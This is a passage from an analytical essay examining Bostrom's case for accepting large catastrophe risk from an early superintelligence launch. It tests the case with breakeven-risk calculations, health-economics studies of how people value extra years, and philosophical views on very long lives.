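An 85-year-old can expect to live six more years and has only a 20% chance of being alive when the therapies arrive. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 years, so the breakeven risk is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. The breakeven risk is higher for a 60-year-old, who has almost four times as many years to lose but will probably live to benefit. With a ten-year wait, people in their seventies should accept the most risk, and a 90-year-old should accept less than a 20-year-old.

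The wait also gives an 85-year-old less reason to care about the launch date. Postponing the launch by a year would lower their chance of receiving the therapies from 20% to about 16%, and they would lose less than half a year on average. In a catastrophe, they would lose all six of the years they expect, along with any chance of more.

If the therapies add 1,360 years instead of 20, however, the breakeven risk is 96% at age 85 and about 89% at 90, even with a ten-year wait. So the claim that old people should want to hurry holds only if the therapies arrive very soon or add a great many years for those who survive until then. If ten years of trials produce only a few good new drugs, a risky launch may not benefit people that old.

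### Rich and poor countries

Bostrom argues that poor people should want an earlier AI launch than rich people, because they generally have worse health and shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but he says it doesn't disappear.

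This answers the objection for breakeven risk, but not for timing, which depends on the annual death rate. A young, poor country can have a lower death rate than an old, rich one, even if its people die younger. If the rate is 0.6% in the poor country and 1.2% in the rich one, the launch-now thresholds are about 5% and 10% when only years count. On average, people in the poor country should therefore be willing to wait longer.

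Larger gains in quality of life for poor people could reverse this. If a successful launch makes life ten times as good in the poor country and twice as good in the rich one, then with a 3% discount rate the threshold is 23% in the poor country and 18% in the rich one. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore plausible, but mainly because poor people could gain so much from a richer world, and only if they would share in it.

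The therapies might not reach everyone, or might reach some people late. A commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get to live for 1,400 years, which would raise the average person's life expectancy by about four hours. If the therapies instead reached poor countries ten years late, the delay would affect old people there in the same way as ten years of clinical trials. For an 85-year-old who would otherwise get a therapy immediately, a ten-year delay would lower the breakeven risk from 63% to 25%.

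## What risks do people accept when their own remaining years are at stake?

Most of the calculations so far assume that people want to maximise their life expectancy. If so, someone with 4 years left should accept up to a 60% risk of death from a treatment that would otherwise give them 10. Real patients are somewhat more cautious. In 1994, Stiggelbout and colleagues asked people with testicular cancer to compare a guaranteed number of healthy years with an even chance of 10 healthy years or death. The median patient valued the gamble the same as 4 guaranteed years, although it offered 5 on average, according to *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005). That patient would accept up to a 50% risk of death, rather than 60%, to turn 4 years into 10.

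### How researchers measure attitudes to lifespan

The 4 years in this example are the patient's certainty equivalent, the certain outcome a person considers as good as a gamble. It is below the gamble's average outcome for people who are averse to risk and above it for people who enjoy risk.

A standard gamble measures the highest risk of death a person would accept for a cure. Researchers might ask someone with severe arthritis to imagine an operation that would either restore full health for the next 20 years or kill them at once, then vary the risk of death. If the person would accept a risk of at most 15%, a year with arthritis gets a quality weight of 0.85. The AI gamble has the same form, except that success is supposed to add years as well as improve them.

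The time trade-off involves no risk. In its usual form, described in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, people say how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in a given state of illness. If they say 7, a year of the illness normally counts as 0.7 of a healthy year.

This last step assumes that the tenth year of life is worth as much as the first. Many researchers instead assume that the value of living for T years is proportional to T raised to a power α. If α is 1, every year counts equally. If α is below 1, each additional year is worth less than the one before. The curvature over life-years, γ, is 1 − α. With an α of 0.65, someone who would trade 10 years of illness for 7 healthy ones values a year of illness at 0.79 of a healthy year, because the 3 years they gave up were the ones they valued least.

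The cancer patients' answer fits an α of about 0.76, since 0.4 raised to that power is about a half. But Bleichrodt and Pinto point out that the patients might instead value every year equally and treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%. That would produce the same answer, since 40% of 10 years is 4 years. People often misjudge or distort probabilities in this way, so we can't tell from a single gamble whether they care less about later years or dislike taking chances.

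### How quickly do further years lose value?

Bleichrodt and Pinto designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having one of two equally likely diseases, A or B, and to choose a treatment before finding out which one they had. One treatment would give them 55 more years if they had A, and immediate death if they had B. The other would give them 45 more years if they had A. Each student set the number of years it would give them if they had B. The median student needed 2.3 years with disease B to make up for losing ten years with disease A.

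The researchers then added those 2.3 years to the first treatment and repeated the question. The second treatment now had to offer 5.1 years with disease B. Further rounds gave 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. Each increase made up for the same ten-year loss, so the student valued the last increase, of 5.3 years, the same as the first 2.3 years. Distorted probabilities can't explain this pattern, because any distortion would have affected every round equally.

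After the researchers excluded two students, 59% of the rest valued each further year less than the one before, 27% valued all years equally, and 2% valued each further year more. The average α was 0.74. A second experiment asked 32 other students about years with back pain or migraine. The average α was 0.81 for back pain and 0.75 for migraine, neither significantly different from the first result.

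*A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues (published in 2006 as *Towards a better QALY model*), found a stronger decline in a larger survey of the general population in Spain. The researchers asked 977 people time trade-off questions about 10 years in various states of health. They then used the answers to predict how another 300 people would compare a year of illness with a year split between full health and very severe illness, with nine healthy years following either. When the model counted every year equally, its predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of 41 states of health. With an α of 0.65, they were significantly wrong for only 9.

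The unit of time also affects the answer. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, Craig, Rand and colleagues had 5,367 people choose online between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. The estimate of α was 0.415 overall, but 0.403 for lifespans given in days, 0.509 in weeks, 0.541 in months and 0.654 in years. Doubling a lifespan would increase its value by 57% according to the estimate for years, but by only 32% according to the one for days.

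Not every study has found a decline. Doctor et al. (2004) say that tests have generally contradicted the assumptions behind QALYs, but Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues report that an earlier test by Doctor's team gave considerable support to counting every year equally.

Bostrom takes his measures of caution from this literature. He sets γ at 0.15, 0.26 or 0.35 (α values of 0.85, 0.74 and 0.65) and uses the middle figure in his main models. He describes γ as the degree of risk aversion, but neither study he cites for it measures dislike of risk itself. The Barcelona method was designed to cancel out the way people distort probabilities, and the Spanish survey involved no risk at all. People who also dislike gambling with their lives will be more cautious than his models suggest.

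### Losing years hurts more than gaining them helps

Much of that extra caution seems to come from loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, measured it in 104 students with an average age of about 20. The students imagined that they would die painlessly of a disease at 70, and chose between drugs that could lengthen or shorten their lives.

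As a group, the students weighed a lost year about twice as heavily as a gained one, and about 90 of the 104 were loss-averse. The value of additional years hardly declined for the group, with a median α of 0.96 for gains in full health, but hardly any individual student resembled this average. By one measure, 55 students valued each additional year less than the one before, and 49 valued it more.

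These results suggest that people may refuse a gamble because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A student who values all years equally but counts losses double will refuse an even chance of gaining or losing 10 years, and will accept only if the gain is at least 20. Anyone who assumed the student refused because later years matter less to them would underestimate how much the student values a long life.

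That mistake can lead to absurd conclusions, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed for gambles with money. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing 10 days of life or gaining 11, however many years they have left. If the declining value of further days were the only reason, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing 100 days or living forever. In *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, Lipman and Attema (2019) tested the paradox in an experiment and concluded that their results support theories that include loss aversion.

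The next table shows the highest risk of immediate death that someone with 40 years left should accept for a longer life, according to each of these findings. The first row counts every year equally. The last row also counts years equally, except that it gives lost years twice the weight of gained ones.

| How the person values years | 44 years if successful | 60 years | 80 years | 115 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
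| All years equal | 9% | 33% | 50% | 65% |
| α = 0.74 (Bleichrodt and Pinto) | 7% | 26% | 40% | 54% |
| α = 0.65 (Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues) | 6% | 23% | 36% | 50% |
| α = 0.415 (Craig and colleagues, all units) | 4% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Losses count double (Lipman and colleagues) | 5% | 20% | 33% | 48% |

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even if winning also brought an extra year or $10,000. He cites no survey, but the estimates support his view. With 40 years left and an α of 0.74, a person should refuse the coin flip unless winning gives them about 102 years, which is 22 more than double. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should require 120 years.

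Yet the same estimates imply that people are surprisingly willing to take smaller risks. For a 10% risk of death, a person who counts all years equally needs about 4 extra years. An α of 0.74 raises this to 6 years, double weight for losses raises it to 9, and an α of 0.415 raises it only to 12. If these findings carried over to AI, most people should accept a 10% risk of being killed for about a decade of extra life.

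### What counts as a loss?

Because of loss aversion, the risk people will accept depends on what they regard as their normal lifespan. Someone who takes the next 40 years for granted will see a catastrophe as the loss of those years, as a healthy person playing Russian roulette would. If a successful launch would give that person 60 years instead of 40, they should accept a risk of up to 20%.

Someone else facing the same facts and odds might think of 60 years as normal, perhaps because they expect AI to cure most diseases. For them, never launching means losing 20 years for certain, while launching means a chance of losing all 60. Since both outcomes are losses, the double weight applies to both and doesn't change the comparison, so the person should accept a risk of up to 33%.

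Whether people see AI as more like roulette or surgery could therefore change their choices even if they agreed about every number. Similarly, researchers can tell people to imagine living to 70 but can't be sure that they actually imagine it. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* uses a model in which the reference point, the outcome from which people measure gains and losses, can change from one task to another.

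Whether loss aversion should affect the decision is debatable. Health economists often treat it as an error to remove from their data, as the title of *QALYs without bias?* suggests. If they are right, the risk worth accepting is higher than people's answers imply. But the fear of losing a life already under way, with its plans and attachments, is not obviously a mistake, and anyone who wants to override it on other people's behalf needs to justify doing so.

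### Are sick people bolder?

Patients are often cautious, even though people who are likely to die soon have less to lose and so should accept greater risks for a cure. In 1978, McNeil and colleagues studied the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery can kill a patient immediately but may offer a better chance of long survival. Bleichrodt and Pinto list this study among several that found people averse to gambling with the length of their lives.

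Caution could change which treatment a patient should choose. Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten and gives the others 5.7 years, while radiation gives everyone 5 years. The operation gives slightly more years on average, 5.13 instead of 5, but a patient with an α of 0.74 should choose radiation, because the extra 0.7 years are not worth a one-in-ten chance of dying now. A doctor who compared only average survival would wrongly recommend the operation to this patient.

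Other patients make the opposite choice. In 2012, Lakdawalla and colleagues found that most of the cancer patients they surveyed preferred a treatment with a chance of much longer survival to one with a similar average but a narrower range of outcomes, a preference for what they called "hopeful" gambles. For example, a patient might choose an even chance of living 1 year or 5 years over a certain 3 years.

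The two findings may be compatible. Someone who expects to die within a year or two may treat that time as the baseline and any longer survival as a gain. An operation they might not survive threatens the little time they have, whereas a drug with uncertain benefits may seem to offer hope without that threat. If so, dying patients might welcome a chance of AI-designed drugs but still oppose a launch that could kill them immediately. The findings could also differ because the patients or the questions did, so neither shows how sick people in general would respond to the AI gamble.

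Poor health alone doesn't seem to make people more willing to take risks with the length of their lives. The Barcelona students gave similar answers whether they imagined living in good health, with back pain or with migraine. Lipman and colleagues likewise found no consistent change in loss aversion across four states of health. But the participants were mostly healthy young people imagining an illness, which may be very different from having one.

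### Do old people have less to lose?

In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, some hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year to spend the rest in excellent health. If each month counts equally, such a patient should accept at most about an 8% risk of death for a cure that improved the year without lengthening it.

According to Bostrom, the people who made decisions on these patients' behalf consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to trade away time. When the researchers asked surviving patients again a year later, they were willing to give up even less time. Some of them may have felt better by then than they had in hospital. Still, old people probably don't consider their remaining years almost worthless.

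This doesn't refute the argument that the old should accept a greater risk for a longer life. The patients were asked to give up time for better health, while the AI gamble offers both more time and better health. A person of 80 who values each remaining month would presumably also value 20 more healthy years. With 9 years left and an α of 0.74, that person should accept a risk of up to 58% to gain those 20 years, compared with 26% for someone who has 40 years left. The limit is higher for the older person because 20 years is a larger gain relative to the time they have left, and the calculation doesn't assume that the old care less about living.

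These studies also don't show whether people become more or less cautious as they age. The students in both samples were at a different stage of life from the hospital patients, and the researchers asked the students and patients different questions. A fair test would offer the same gambles to people of all ages, with lifespans adjusted to the years each person had left.

### From 25 years to 1,400

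Nobody in these experiments considered living for centuries. The Spanish survey covered 10-year periods, and the second round of answers the researchers tried to predict differed only in the first year. The Barcelona students' answers give a curve for the value of life up to about 25 years. Their choices also involved lifespans of 45 and 55 years, which roughly test whether the curve continues the same way.

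If an α of 0.74 applied throughout and the students gave both diseases equal weight, they would have asked for about 3.8 years with disease B to make up for losing ten years with disease A. The median answer was only 2.3. Perhaps they cared less about the years between 45 and 55 than the curve implies. Or they may have given the better outcome a weight of 40% instead of 50%, which would lower the predicted answer to about 2.2. Extending the curve to 1,400 years depends on the second explanation being right.

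The type of curve matters even more. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve, in which each year is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, and it matched the students' answers about as well as the power curve. For years in good health, the median result corresponds to a discount rate of about 4.6% a year. The two curves are hard to tell apart over 25 years, but 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 on the power curve and only about 1.2 times as much on the exponential curve.

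Some evidence supports the power curve. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues found that it predicted people's answers much better than the exponential curve, which did only slightly better than counting every year equally. Bostrom therefore uses the power curve in his main models and tests the exponential curve as an alternative. But a better fit over 10 years can't show which curve is right over a thousand years.

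Bostrom's models also reduce the problem by discounting future years at 3% before applying the curve. If life after a launch is twice as good, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 65 quality-adjusted years today, which is much closer to the lifespans people considered in the experiments.

The discounting creates another difficulty, because the students may have valued later years less out of impatience, because they thought they would already have lived long enough, or both. Bleichrodt and Pinto mention both explanations, but their method can't separate them. If impatience caused part of the decline, Bostrom counts it twice when he combines a 3% discount rate with a γ of 0.26. This would make his models understate the acceptable risk, but they also leave out loss aversion, which makes them overstate it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

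### How far can we trust hypothetical answers?

Researchers can't make people's lives depend on their answers, so all of these choices are imaginary. Bleichrodt and Pinto cite a review which found that real payments made answers to tasks like theirs less variable without changing the general pattern. But those experiments used moderate sums of money, so they are probably weak evidence about decisions in which the participants could die.

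People's answers are also unstable. In the study by Lipman and colleagues, between 37% and 49% of students, depending on the measure used, were loss-averse for some states of health but not others, with no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that people may not have precise preferences about such questions, and that early errors may have affected later answers because each question built on the previous one.

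Averaging can cancel out much of this noise, so the finding that people are somewhat cautious is fairly secure. Studies have found this among students, patients and the general population, using several methods. The exact value of γ is much less certain, because it depends on whether researchers separate gains from losses and even on whether they describe a lifespan in days or years.

### Would people accept a risk from AI?

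Haggstrom suspects that almost nobody would take the gamble in Bostrom's models. He doesn't expect the average person to accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that, if asked what risk they would accept, they would more likely dismiss the question as absurd.

This is a guess, and Haggstrom offers no survey data for it. But if he is right, the declining value of further years can't be the reason. Someone with 40 years left who refused a 1% risk of death for a life 25 times as long would need an α of about 0.003, which means valuing the extra 960 years at about 1% of the original 40. None of the experiments found an α close to that low. Loss aversion doesn't explain it either, because a lost year would have to count for more than 2,000 times as much as a gained one.

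People who refused would probably have other reasons. They might not believe AI could deliver such a long life, or might not want one if their friends and family died at the usual age. They might also object to risking everyone else's life along with their own. A question about AI would miss this objection if it mentioned only the respondent's own death, but if it mentioned human extinction, the answers would reflect moral views as well as attitudes to personal risk.

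The surveys behind the usual estimates of AI risk measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. A person can think the risk is 5% and consider even 1% unacceptable, or think it is 20% and want to proceed. To measure acceptable risk, researchers would have to tell respondents what the benefits are, when they would arrive, who would receive them, and what would happen without a launch. They would also have to say whether a safer launch would be possible later, since someone might refuse a 10% risk today only because they expected the risk to fall to 5% in a few years.

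Comparing support for slower AI across age groups would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their own interests, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. Some may also misunderstand their interests or give the answer they think others approve of. An old person might oppose an early launch for the sake of a grandchild, despite standing to benefit from it. A young person who could safely wait might support one in the hope of profit or glory.

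## How much is a very long life worth to the person who would live it?

Bostrom's 97% figure gives the thousandth year after a successful launch the same weight as the first. The experiments behind his γ of 0.26 suggest that later years are worth less. If so, the risk worth taking depends on how quickly years lose value over centuries, and none of those experiments covered periods that long.

### Two ways for years to lose value

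On the power curve that Bostrom uses in his main models, another T years of life are worth

u(T) = T^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

If γ is below 1, immediate death is worth zero, so launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

With a γ of 0.26, the breakeven risk falls from 97% to 93%. Bostrom tries values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, which give breakeven risks from 95% to 90%, and concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically change the result. That is true within his range, but a γ of 0.9 lowers the breakeven risk to 30%.

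On the exponential curve, where years lose value at a fixed yearly rate κ, T years are worth

u(T) = (1 − e^(−κT)) / κ

and no life, however long, can be worth more than 1/κ. At 5% a year, that limit equals 20 years at full value, and someone with 40 years left already has 86% of it. The breakeven risk is therefore about 14%, whether success would bring 1,400 years or a billion.

The table below gives breakeven risks for someone with 40 years left. The second column shows how long a life they would have to win before accepting a 50% chance of immediate death.

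| How extra years lose value | Years needed for a coin flip | Success gives 100 years | 1,400 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 80 | 60% | 97% | 99.996% |
| Power curve, γ = 0.26 | 102 | 49% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Power curve, γ = 0.5 | 160 | 37% | 83% | 99.4% |
| Power curve, γ = 0.9 | 40,960 | 9% | 30% | 64% |
| Exponential curve, 1% a year | 108 | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| Exponential curve, 5% a year | No number is enough | 13% | 14% | 14% |

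A power curve with a γ of 0.26 and an exponential curve that declines by 1% a year give almost the same answers for the coin flip and for a gamble on 100 years. For 1,400 years, the power curve gives a breakeven risk of 93% and the exponential curve gives 67%, so a person with the first curve would accept an 80% risk and a person with the second would refuse it.

On the power curve with a γ of 0.26, people should risk all their remaining years on a coin flip if winning would multiply those years by about 2.55, however many they have left. Someone with 40 years left should stake them on a flip for 102, and after winning should stake the 102 for 260, then the 260 for 664, and the 664 for 1,695. Accepting a 93% risk for 1,400 years is like agreeing in advance to almost four of these flips in a row. A person who took the first flip but refused to risk the 102 years would not fit the curve, but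 wouldn't be obviously unreasonable.

The exponential curve that Bostrom tests can't have much effect. He applies it after a 3% discount rate has reduced a successful launch, with life twice as good, to about 65 quality-adjusted years. Under the curve, each additional discounted year is worth only 0.4% less than the one before, so the total can't exceed 250, which is far above 65. With these assumptions the breakeven risk is 69%, compared with 61% for his power curve and 72% for no curve. Most of the caution comes from the discounting, which itself limits how much a very long life can be worth.

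### Is there a ceiling on the value of a life?

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that both kinds of curve have implications that are hard to accept. They imagine that God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower. Each exchange looks worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability of getting them. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

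Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to choose between risky prospects has one of three unattractive features. A "reckless" theory lets a tiny chance of a long enough life outweigh any certain benefit. A "timid" theory sometimes rejects a slightly higher risk no matter how much larger the prize is. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

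A power curve with γ below 1 implies that people should take reckless gambles for a long enough life. With a γ of 0.26, someone with 40 years left should accept a 99.9% risk of death for the remaining chance of living a million years. The exponential curve leads to overly timid choices when people already expect to live a long time. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it implies that someone who expected 500 more years should refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of death in exchange for a million years.

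People can evaluate the AI gamble without settling what happens at such extremes. If the best possible future is worth n times as much to a person as the life they can already expect, their breakeven risk can't exceed 1 − 1/n. Someone who thinks no life could be more than twice as good as the one ahead of them should never accept more than a 50% risk, and for someone who would say ten times, the limit is 90%. Most people would probably find n easier to think about than γ.

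Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the total value of happy years has a limit, and doubt even more that the total badness of terrible years does. If each additional good year adds less value while additional bad years stay just as bad, the possibility of an outcome worse than death matters much more. With the 5% exponential curve, a successful launch adds the equivalent of only 2.7 full-value years for a person who already has 40 years left. About a 1 in 500 chance of being trapped in 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a full-value year is good, would cancel that gain even with no risk of extinction.

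Adding up years can also favour long lives of poor quality. For example, 1,400 years at a tenth of normal quality would be worth 140 normal years, more than anyone now lives. Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, argues that comparing lives resembles comparing populations, with the stages of one life in place of different people. *Lifespan Dilemma*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, likewise connects puzzles about very long lives with the "repugnant conclusion", in which a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happier one. Judging a life by its average quality per year would avoid this result, but then 1,400 years would be no better than 80 of the same quality, and nobody should take any risk to gain the extra years.

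### Counting from today or from birth

If γ is 1 or more, the power curve rules out every gamble that could kill a person immediately. The value of T years is the logarithm of T when γ is exactly 1, and at 1 or any higher γ it falls without limit as T approaches zero. Immediate death then counts as infinitely bad, so no prize can make up for even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. People accept small risks of sudden death whenever they cross a road, so a γ of 1 or more can't describe how anybody treats such risks, though it might describe how a person compares 20 more years with 60.

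The problem arises because the model counts only the years after today. A 40-year-old who dies in a catastrophe has still had 40 years. If that person judges whole lives, the choice is between a life of 80 years and a gamble on 40 or 1,440. Immediate death is no longer infinitely bad, and the breakeven risk is 81% with a γ of 1 and 49% with a γ of 2. The experiments covered only future years, so we can't infer from them what γ people would have when judging their whole lives.

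Counting from today can also make delay worthwhile even if AI never becomes safer. On a power curve, the first few years ahead are worth far more than later ones, so people gain a lot by living a little longer before they gamble. With Bostrom's main assumptions and a constant 50% risk, the best delay is about 1.7 years. But after 1.7 years, the survivors are in exactly the same position, so by the same calculation they should wait another 1.7 years. If safety does improve, this extra delay shrinks along with the risk, but it still accounts for part of the 4.4-year wait that is optimal in Bostrom's model when a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year.

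Bostrom also applies his curve to life expectancy rather than to the years people actually live. He averages over ordinary deaths first, so his calculation includes risk aversion only for death from AI. Suppose a heart condition gives someone an even chance of dying now or living 80 more years. Bostrom's method treats this as 40 years, but if a γ of 0.26 applied to the actual outcomes, the gamble would be worth only about 31 certain years. People have no good reason to be risk-averse about death from AI but not about death from heart disease.

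Correcting this makes little difference for the power curve. If the risk of death stays constant before and after the launch, the correction lowers the value of both futures by the same proportion, so the breakeven risk remains 93%. With the 5% exponential curve, the breakeven risk rises from 14% to 32%, because a constant 2.5% hazard kills many people within a few years and a successful launch would give them years they value highly. Real lifespans vary less than a constant hazard implies, so for most people the breakeven risk is between 14% and 32%.

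### What a person loses by dying

Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because by then nobody is there to suffer. If he was right, neither death in a painless catastrophe nor death from ageing would harm the person who died, so a self-interested person would have little reason to take the gamble. The usual reply, known as the deprivation account, is that death is bad because it deprives someone of good life they would otherwise have had. This supports Bostrom's claim that ordinary death is not a safe baseline. If superintelligence could have given an 80-year-old another 1,400 years, dying at 80 is a far greater loss than people usually suppose.

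On the simplest version of the account, the loss is proportional to the amount of good life a person misses. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, 93% of the expected years come more than a century after the launch. Gustafsson and Kosonen reach a similar result in *Prudential Longtermism* with less optimistic figures. If a 30-year-old American has an 8% chance of benefiting from anti-ageing medicine, most of their expected years are already more than a century away. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on whether people have reason to care that much about themselves so far ahead.

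McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, argues that they may not. He starts from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a surgeon transplants each half of a dying man's brain into a different body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, but he seems to have lost little that matters. Parfit concluded that it is rational to care about one's future because of the psychological ties that normally come with identity, such as memories, beliefs and desires, rather than because of identity itself.

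Unlike identity, these ties can be weak or strong, and they usually weaken over time. McMahan infers that a person's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely they are tied to the self who will enjoy it. His main reason is that this explains why the death of a teenager is worse than that of a fetus, which loses more years but has almost no connection to the person it would become. He doesn't apply the view to lives of many centuries, but it implies that if a 40-year-old would share few memories, relationships or goals with herself at 900, she loses less by missing that part of her life than the number of years suggests.

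McMahan doesn't say how fast the ties fade. If they fade at a steady rate, the calculation is the same as for discounting. The breakeven risk is 69% if they fade by 1% a year, 54% at 2% and 32% at 5%. But they might not fade to nothing. If they fade by 5% a year towards a minimum of a tenth of their present strength, the breakeven risk is 90%, because even weak concern adds up over 1,400 years. If the minimum is a hundredth, the breakeven risk is 59%.

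Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a minimum. Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish direct psychological connections, such as remembering what one did, from continuity, which requires only an overlapping chain of such connections. A woman of 900 may remember nothing about being 40, but she remembers being 850, when she remembered being 800, and so on. If an unbroken chain is enough, she matters to the 40-year-old as much as any other future self. But if each link is slightly imperfect and the losses multiply, she soon matters very little. With a loss of 1% a year, 37% of the original strength remains after a century and less than 0.01% after a thousand years.

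John Broome objects that, on McMahan's view, a person's interests at different times can conflict. At 30, she could have a strong interest in living from 90 to 95 and take steps to make sure she does, yet at 90 have good reason to refuse the treatment that would keep her alive. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, replies that acting against one's later interests isn't always irrational. He cites Parfit's young Russian socialist, who signs away the estates he will inherit because he expects to lose his ideals. On McMahan's view, someone may likewise rationally refuse the AI gamble today even if, were she to take it and it succeeded, she would be glad of it for centuries.

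Broome also thinks that, from his present point of view, dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him, however little the infant had at stake. By the same reasoning, the 900-year-old's gratitude should count in favour of the gamble. McMahan answers that such an interest can never go unsatisfied, because only people who have already survived have it. He seems right that a merely possible person's gratitude is a weak reason to risk one's life. But his account concerns what people have reason to care about at a particular time, not how good their lives are as a whole. It can explain why a 40-year-old would refuse to risk her next few decades for a distant future, but it doesn't show that a life of 1,400 years would be hardly better than one of 80.

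### Boredom and the full cup

Bernard Williams gave a different reason for doubt in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play and an opera who took an elixir of life and has been 42 for 300 years. She is healthy, but bored and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take any more of the elixir. Williams thought anyone with a settled character would end up like her, because everything that could matter to such a person would eventually have happened. Someone whose character kept changing might stay interested, but would eventually have so little in common with the person who first took the elixir that this earlier person would have little reason to want the extra years.

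In 1994, John Martin Fischer replied that people can enjoy many pleasures, such as music and good food, again and again if they leave enough time in between. The philosopher Larry Temkin is less hopeful, and says he has heard his favourite rock music so often that he no longer enjoys it much. Gustafsson and Kosonen jokingly suggest that he try new music. People do keep producing new things to enjoy, and a world with superintelligence would presumably produce more.

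Even if Williams is right, boredom comes too late to change the calculation much. Suppose everyone who survives a launch has 300 good years, like Elina, and life afterwards is worth nothing to them. If earlier years count equally, the breakeven risk falls only from 97% to 85%. If boredom sets in after a century, it is 59%. This assumes that people who are tired of life can end it, as Elina does. If they couldn't, the dull centuries might count against the gamble.

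Boredom after 70 years or so would be a more serious challenge. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, life fills a person like a cup, so dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. For a 40-year-old who holds this view, a successful launch is useful mainly because it makes reaching 70 almost certain. At American death rates, they can already expect about 28 of the 30 years they want, so they should accept at most about a 6% risk of catastrophe. If life after the launch were twice as good, they should accept up to 53%. Bostrom agrees that the hope of a better life, unlike that of a longer one, would still matter on this view.

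He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness, failing abilities and the deaths of friends. People who say that 70 or 80 years are enough may be imagining more years with those problems. Rejuvenation would restore their health and give their friends and families long lives too. As further evidence, he cites the hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up little time for better health. He distinguishes the full-cup view from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise die before the normal age. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, whereas the full-cup view would still treat 70 years as enough.

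Bostrom's answer works well against the idea that life stops being good at a certain age. A strict version of the full-cup view also implies that a healthy 75-year-old loses almost nothing by dying, which hardly anyone believes about their own parents. But restoring people's youth doesn't answer Williams, because Elina was healthy and still tired of living. It also doesn't show that the tenth century of a life would be worth as much as the first.

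### Can it be rational to be more cautious still?

So far, the only reason for caution has been that later years are worth less than earlier ones. According to expected utility theory, a rational person can be cautious only in this way, because once they have decided how good each outcome is, they should choose the option with the highest expected value. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, describes this theory as the reigning orthodoxy among decision theorists.

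The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects it in the book that Briggs was reviewing. She argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, and still reasonably differ over how much weight to give the worst case. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a person's attitude to risk to those two elements. She doesn't claim that everyone must be this cautious. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose.

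For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula starts with the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability p:

value = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of success counts as only 25%. If this person values all years equally and has 40 left, a launch with a 50% risk is worth 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 years. That is half the 700 years given by ordinary expected utility, but still far more than 40. The breakeven chance of success is the square root of 1/35, or 17%, so the breakeven risk falls from 97% to 83%. If later years also lose value with a γ of 0.26, it falls to 73%.

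This extra caution matters more when success gives fewer years. If success gives 60 years, the breakeven risk falls from 33% to 18%. But the caution doesn't limit the risk worth accepting for a very long life, because enough extra years can make up for any risk short of certain death. A person who squares probabilities and values all years equally should accept a risk of up to 99.4% for a million years.

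The main objection is that such a person will make plans and then refuse to carry them out. Suppose this cautious person squares the probability of gaining extra years when deciding how much the chance is worth, and ordinary medicine has an even chance of soon giving them 1,400 years. If medicine fails, they can live out their 40 years or launch superintelligence, with an 85% risk of death and a 15% chance of 1,400 years. Before they know whether medicine will succeed, planning to launch if it fails gives them a 57.5% chance of 1,400 years, which they value at 463 years. Planning not to launch guarantees 40 years and adds a 50% chance of 1,360 more, which they value at 380 years in total. They should therefore plan to launch. But once medicine has failed, they value launching at only about 32 years, so they would choose to live out their 40 instead.

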